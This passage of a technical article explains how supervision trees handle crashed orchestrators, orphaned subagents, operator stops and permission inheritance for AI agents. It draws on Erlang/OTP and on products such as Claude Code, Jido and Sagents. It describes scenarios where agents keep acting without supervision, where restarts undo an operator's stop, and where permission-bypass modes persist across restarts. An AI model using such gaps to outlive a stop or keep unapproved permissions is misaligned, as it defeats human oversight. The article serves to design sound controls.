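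For the other processes, the developer can use the `temporary` type and let ordinary code in the orchestrator's program read the log, make the check, and request a new child. The model needn't take part unless the check finds something unexpected. Some outcomes will stay unknown even after the check. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorization before an agent takes an action that nothing can compensate for. Retrying such an action calls for at least as much care as the first attempt.

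The table lists payments twice because their category depends on the provider. A payment is idempotent if it has a valid key. Otherwise it is in the same category as e-mails, because a refund may not fully undo it if the money arrives late or leaves out a fee.

| Kind of action | Example | Restart type | Check before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Searching for flights | `transient` | None for side effects, but fetch prices and seats again |
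| Idempotent | Setting a meal preference, or paying with a stored key | `transient` | The key hasn't expired, and the request matches the one in the log |
| Reversible | Holding a seat, or changing a file that has a backup | `temporary`, with a new child after the check | Whether the change exists, and if so, whether to keep it or undo it |
| Irreversible | Sending an e-mail, or paying without a key | `temporary`, with a new child only if the action didn't happen | The sent mail or the airline's bookings, after any known delay; if the outcome is still unknown, a person decides |

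## Whether a subagent should stop when its orchestrator does

A restart type determines what happens after the Booking subagent crashes, but the developer needs a separate rule for when the orchestrator crashes and Booking is still healthy. One such rule is fate-sharing, under which a component ends whenever one it depends on ends. An Erlang link has this effect when the orchestrator exits abnormally and Booking doesn't trap exits. The developer can adopt fate-sharing for Search without adopting it for Booking.

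### Reasons to stop them together

An orphaned subagent spends money on results that no process will read. If twelve Search subagents each use €0.10 of model calls a minute and keep running for an hour after their orchestrator crashes, they waste €72.

An orphan also works from old instructions. If the traveller cancels the trip, the message goes to the orchestrator, so Booking never receives it. If a restarted orchestrator begins from the original task without a record of the old subagents, it may start a second Booking while the first is still paying. Stopping the old Booking first prevents the overlap, although the new one still has to find out whether the payment went through.

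Fate-sharing also lets a person stop every agent in a tree with one command at the top. Since version 29, OTP has included `supervisor:stop`, which makes a supervisor terminate all its children and then exit. By default, the supervisor exits with the reason `normal`, so its parent would immediately restart it if it were a permanent child. Erlang/OTP also warns against calling the function from a process below that supervisor, because the two would wait for each other until a time limit expired. To cancel its own trip, an orchestrator should therefore send the request to a process outside the trip's tree, which can then call the function.

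### Reasons to let the subagent continue

An orchestrator's crash is not evidence that its subagents were doing bad work. Suppose Search has spent 18 minutes on a 20-minute fare comparison when the orchestrator fails on a malformed message. Under fate-sharing, Search stops too, and its replacement has to repeat those 18 minutes of work.

Whether Search should finish depends on how likely it is that someone will use the result. Let *w* be the work already done, *r* the work remaining, and *u* the chance that a new orchestrator or a person will want the answer. Stopping wastes *w* if somebody wants the answer, and continuing wastes *r* if nobody does. Continuing is cheaper on average when

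*u* × *w* > (1 − *u*) × *r*

which is the same as

*u* > *r* / (*w* + *r*)

The right-hand side is the share of the work that remains. With two of its 20 minutes left, Search should continue if the chance that its result will be used is above 10%. With 18 minutes left, that chance has to be above 90%. The formula accounts only for the work required, so it suits Search but not Booking, which can also spend the traveller's money.

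The other objection to fate-sharing is that the exit signal may arrive during an external operation, such as a payment.

### When the orchestrator dies during a payment

Suppose Booking sends the €240 payment request at 14:05:10, the orchestrator crashes at 14:05:12, and the airline replies at 14:05:30. If a link ends Booking at 14:05:12, the airline still charges the card, but the log contains only the request, not its outcome. If Booking survives another 18 seconds, it can record the ticket number, and a new orchestrator can have Mail send the confirmation.

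Stopping Booking here saves no money and loses the receipt. If the orchestrator had crashed at 14:05:08, before Booking sent the request, stopping Booking would have prevented a payment that the traveller might no longer want. The case for fate-sharing is therefore strong for actions that a subagent has not begun, but weak once it is only waiting for a result. Booking can stop sending new requests when the orchestrator has gone and still wait for the reply to the last one.

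The decision is harder for a return trip when Booking has paid for the outbound flight but not the return. If it stops, the traveller has no flight home. If it continues, it spends more money while nobody is available to correct it. The traveller asked for both flights, and that request still stands after the orchestrator crashes, but not after the traveller or an operator deliberately stops the job.

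Booking can't reliably tell from the orchestrator's exit reason whether the orchestrator crashed or an operator stopped it. An error description suggests a crash. But `shutdown` may come from an operator's orderly stop or from a supervisor that has exceeded its restart limit, and `killed` may mean that an operator killed the orchestrator or that it didn't shut down within its time limit. The program that handles an operator's stop command should therefore record the decision in storage, and Booking should read that record before each new payment.

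### Four arrangements

These are four ways to handle Booking when the orchestrator crashes after the request has left:

| Arrangement | What happens to the payment | Who holds authority meanwhile | If Booking ignores the request to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate death by link | The airline charges the card, and the reply is lost | No agent; a new orchestrator or a person takes over from the log | It can't, unless it traps exits |
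| Trapping the signal and winding down within a time limit | Booking waits for the reply and records it | Booking, only for the request it has already sent | Its supervisor kills it at the limit |
| Continuing under a monitor until a deadline | Booking records the reply and may also buy the return flight | Booking, under its original instructions | It continues until an outside process ends it |
| Transfer to another orchestrator or a person | Booking records the reply and makes no further payments until someone takes over | Nobody until the transfer, then whoever accepted it | Its supervisor can still terminate it |

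Stopping immediately suits the Search subagent, because another process can repeat its work with little effort. This is also the easiest arrangement to test, because a subagent that doesn't trap exits needs no code of its own to stop.

**Winding down** needs a living process to enforce the time limit, and the orchestrator is dead. An OTP supervisor can do this through its shutdown limit, but only when it has a reason to stop the child. The orchestrator's crash provides one if the developer gives the travel supervisor the `rest_for_one` strategy and lists the orchestrator before the subagent supervisor. When the orchestrator crashes, this happens:

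1. The travel supervisor stops the subagent supervisor.
2. The subagent supervisor sends Booking `shutdown` and allows it, say, 30 seconds.
3. Booking receives the ticket number, records it and ends.
4. The travel supervisor starts a new orchestrator and a new subagent supervisor.

The old and new subagents never overlap, although the traveller may wait up to 30 seconds for a new orchestrator. This works only if the travel supervisor would restart the orchestrator. If the orchestrator is a transient child and exits normally, the supervisor leaves the subagents running.

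A replacement should start only after the subagent it replaces has exited. According to Docker's *background agents*, the documentation for a tool that runs subagents in parallel, a stopped task may still be shutting down. The tool's join operation therefore waits until execution has ended instead of returning when the task acknowledges the stop request.

**Continuing until a deadline** is the most permissive of the four, because Booking can take new actions while nothing supervises its decisions. A deadline in Booking's own code is only as reliable as that code. OTP supervisors don't limit how long a healthy child may run, so a separate process has to keep the time and ask the supervisor to terminate Booking.

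Some systems use a lease instead, a right to a task that expires unless the agent renews it. Marcus' *Orphan Task Recovery (Safety Net)* describes a small project that gives every task in progress a short lease as its main way to detect dead agents and recover their tasks. But an agent that fails to renew its lease may only be slow, and giving its task to another agent doesn't stop it. A payment credential that expires at the deadline is safer, because the payment service rejects Booking's requests after that even if Booking is still running.

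**Transfer** cannot move a running process to a new OTP supervisor, because a supervisor's start function has to create the child. It can only change which agent gives the orders. Jido, the Elixir framework, separates the two in this way. According to Jido's *Orphans & Adoption*, parent and child agents are peers under an OTP supervisor, and the framework tracks their relationship with stored references and monitors. A transfer proceeds like this:

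1. The coordinator (Jido's orchestrator) starts a child with the setting `on_parent_death: :emit_orphan`.
2. The coordinator dies. The child survives and receives a signal that it is now an orphan.
3. A replacement coordinator adopts the child by its identifier.
4. The child reports to the new coordinator. If the child later restarts, it reads the new relationship from a store.

Between the second and third steps, the child has no current parent, so it has nobody to report to or ask. Booking should use this interval only to collect the airline's reply. The interval also needs a time limit, because an adopter may never come. If the adopter is a person and the crash happens at midnight, the interval may last until morning, and Booking's hold on a seat could expire.

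For a single payment, winding down is the best of the four options, because it preserves the ticket number without letting Booking start anything new. The return flight can wait for the new orchestrator, which can read the log and check whether the traveller still wants it. Transfer makes more sense for a subagent that has already done hours of work, as long as it can pause safely.

### What current products do

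Agent products differ in whether a child stops by default when its parent dies. Jido stops the child unless the developer chooses `:emit_orphan` or `:continue`, the latter of which keeps the child running without a signal. Its documentation suggests `:continue` for long work that should finish without intervention, but advises keeping the default for most hierarchies. It recommends stopping the child when it is useful only while the original coordinator is alive, or when another agent can safely repeat the work later. An orphan's survival doesn't save its state to storage, so a power failure can still erase that state.

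The coding assistant Claude Code has nearly the opposite default for its background sessions. Each session is an operating-system process under a supervisor, and the session's model can start subagents. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, background subagents carry over to the session's next process when the current one stops or restarts, but any shell commands they started end with the old process. A user can set an environment variable to make subagents stop with the process instead. Deleting the session stops everything it carried over. The rule doesn't specify whether a subagent keeps working between the two processes.

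If a user moves a Claude Code session to the background while a workflow in it has subagents running, those subagents carry over but restart from the beginning. Claude Code first shows how many would restart and offers to let them finish. Anthropic mentions the extra model usage, but if a subagent had just paid for something, the larger risk would be that it pays again.

Sagents, another Elixir toolkit, puts each agent and the supervisor of its subagents under a `rest_for_one` supervisor. According to its documentation, an agent crash restarts the subagents' supervisor, which would end the subagents. The documentation also says that all children are temporary. If that includes the agent itself, the two statements conflict, because under OTP's rules the crash of a temporary child doesn't trigger a group restart, and the subagents would survive as orphans. A developer who depends on either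 outcome can test it by crashing an agent on purpose.

Other documentation covers only part of the question. ADK Elixir's *OTP Supervision Tree* explains that a crashed session stays down until a program starts it again, and that a session can save its state during an orderly shutdown, but it doesn't cover what happens to subagents when their parent stops. Docker's runtime stops background agents when it shuts down. According to a copy of its documentation, OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, automatically resumes recently interrupted subagents from their transcripts after its central process restarts, without a decision from a new orchestrator.

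OpenClaw also stops counting an unfinished subagent as active after two hours, or after its configured time limit plus a grace period if that is longer. This keeps dead subagents from counting toward the limit on concurrent subagents, which is eight by default. However, a very slow subagent could still be running after it is dropped from the count, alongside eight others.

### Restarts that undo an operator's stop

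An operator who stops an agent usually expects it to stay stopped, but an OTP supervisor is designed to keep its children running. If the operator sends `kill` directly to a permanent or transient child, the supervisor receives the exit reason `killed`, treats it as abnormal, and restarts the child immediately if the restart limit allows.

The correct command is `supervisor:terminate_child`, which makes the supervisor itself stop the child, so no restart follows. However, the supervisor keeps the child's specification unless the child is temporary, and according to Erlang/OTP, it can restart the child later. Uwejan and Dogdu checked the source code of OTP 28.0 and found that this can happen in a group restart, which includes children that somebody had terminated.

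Suppose Search, Booking and Mail are permanent children under `one_for_all`. At noon, an operator terminates Search because it is flooding an airline's website with requests. At 12:40, Mail crashes on a malformed address. The supervisor restarts all three, and Search begins flooding the website again. Under `rest_for_one`, a crash in any permanent child listed before the stopped one would also restart the stopped one.

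The table shows how long each kind of stop lasts while the same supervisor keeps running. It assumes that the child doesn't trap exits.

| Operator's command | Permanent child | Transient child | Temporary child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct `kill` | Restarts at once | Restarts at once | Stays down |
| Direct `shutdown` | Restarts at once | Stays down until a group restart | Stays down |
| `terminate_child` | Stays down until a group restart | Stays down until a group restart | Stays down |
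| `terminate_child`, then `delete_child` | Stays down | Stays down | Stays down; `delete_child` isn't needed |

None of these commands survives a restart of the supervisor itself. An operator who has stopped an agent for a serious reason therefore needs a record outside the supervision tree, and the program has to consult it at every start. OTP offers a suitable place for the check, because a child's start function may return `ignore`. The supervisor then runs no process for that child and carries on with the others. For Search, the function could look like this:

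```erlang
start_link(Trip) ->
    case stop_list:is_stopped(Trip, search) of
        true  -> ignore;
        false -> gen_server:start_link(?MODULE, Trip, [])
    end.
```

`stop_list` is a module the developer writes to read the operator's decisions from a database. The operator's tool should write the entry before it terminates Search, because a sibling's crash between the two steps could otherwise restart Search. Once the operator removes the entry, `supervisor:restart_child` can start Search again.

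OTP is more reliable when a crash and a stop happen at the same time. When a supervisor terminates a child, it first removes the link and discards any exit signal already waiting from the child, so a crash at that moment doesn't cause a restart. If a child fails during a restart attempt, the supervisor puts the next attempt in its own message queue. According to Uwejan and Dogdu, other requests can then be handled between attempts, so an operator's command can reach a supervisor that is busy with a failing child.

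Terminating one child may also leave more running than the operator intended. If Mail is the trip's significant child, stopping it manually leaves Search and Booking running, because a manual termination doesn't trigger Erlang/OTP's automatic shutdown. An operator who wants to end the whole trip has to stop the trip's supervisor.

Claude Code similarly distinguishes a crash from a stop. Its supervisor restarts a session that exits unexpectedly. If the user moved a session to the background and then ended it with the operating system's `kill` command, the supervisor treats it as stopped and does not restart it. Anthropic documents this exception only for sessions that the user put in the background, so `claude stop` is safer for other sessions. A session that the user deletes from the list stays deleted even after the supervisor restarts, unlike a child deleted from an OTP supervisor.

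Claude Code also treats a stopped subagent differently depending on who stopped it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent stopped by the main conversation's model resumes automatically when that model sends it a message. If the user stopped it, Claude Code refuses the model's message, and only the user can resume the subagent. OTP's supervisor doesn't distinguish between a person's stop and an agent's. The refusal applies only to that subagent, so it wouldn't by itself prevent the model from giving the same task to a new one.

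Some restarts need a person's decision even though nobody ordered the stop. After a computer shuts down, Claude Code waits for the user to reopen each interrupted session. If the session last made progress more than 48 hours earlier, the user must confirm a second time to open it from the list. Claude Code never restarts a background job that consists of a shell command, because that would run the command again.

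### Whether a restarted agent should keep its permissions

A restarted agent might keep all of its predecessor's permissions, as Claude Code's background sessions largely do. A session's permission mode, which determines which actions need the user's consent, persists when the supervisor restarts the process. This includes `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips permission prompts. Keeping the mode is convenient for overnight jobs, because the new process doesn't stop at the first prompt and wait until morning. But if the old process was misbehaving when it crashed, the new one resumes the same conversation with the same permissions.

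A restart can even give an agent more tools than it had before. A user can start a Claude Code background session from a stored agent definition that limits its tools, for instance to reading files. Claude Code restores those limits after a restart, but if the definition no longer exists, the session continues with the default tools and shows a warning. The permission mode still applies. It would be safer to refuse the restart until the user had chosen a new definition, especially since nobody may be watching a background session.

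With Sagents, a program can save an agent's conversation in a database, but the restored agent gets its tools and approval rules from the current code. If a developer adds an approval requirement for deleting files after an incident, an agent restored the next day has to follow it, even if its conversation began under the old rules. This is a safer default, although a long job may stall on a rule that didn't exist when it began.

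A permission is a standing right, such as Booking's access to the payment service, while an approval covers one action, such as the traveller's consent to pay €240 for a particular flight. After an ordinary crash, a new Booking can reasonably inherit the permission because it has the same job. Inheriting the approval is riskier because the old Booking may already have used it. Also, if the program stores the approval only as "payment approved", the new Booking could use it for a different flight at €255.

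The program can prevent both by attaching the approval to the logged request instead of to the process. The approval would cover the step `trip-81-pay-outbound`, with its amount, flight and idempotency key. A new Booking could resend that exact request while the key was valid. If the request changed in any way, the traveller would have to consent again.

Asking for every approval again would be simpler, but a traveller who has approved 20 actions would get 60 more prompts if the agent restarted three times from the beginning. People who see this many prompts may approve them without reading. If the program keeps approvals for unchanged requests, the traveller sees a new prompt only when a request has changed.

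An orphan may have nobody to answer its requests for new approvals, because these often go through the parent. In Sagents, a subagent's request passes up to the parent agent, and in Claude Code the prompt appears in the main session. If nobody answers, the orphan should wait for an adopter or stop, and should never treat silence as approval.

An adopter can give the orphan new instructions, but it can't consent on the user's behalf. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, a message from another agent can't approve a subagent's pending permission prompt or change the permission settings. The adopter may also have fewer permissions than the original orchestrator had. A Claude Code subagent can run in `bypassPermissions` only when the main conversation does, and a system that allows adoption could similarly reduce the orphan's permissions to those of its new orchestrator.

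If an operator stopped the old agent because of what it was doing, its replacement should not inherit its permissions or unused approvals. The operator may have stopped Booking because it had access to the payment service, and restoring that access automatically would partly undo the stop.
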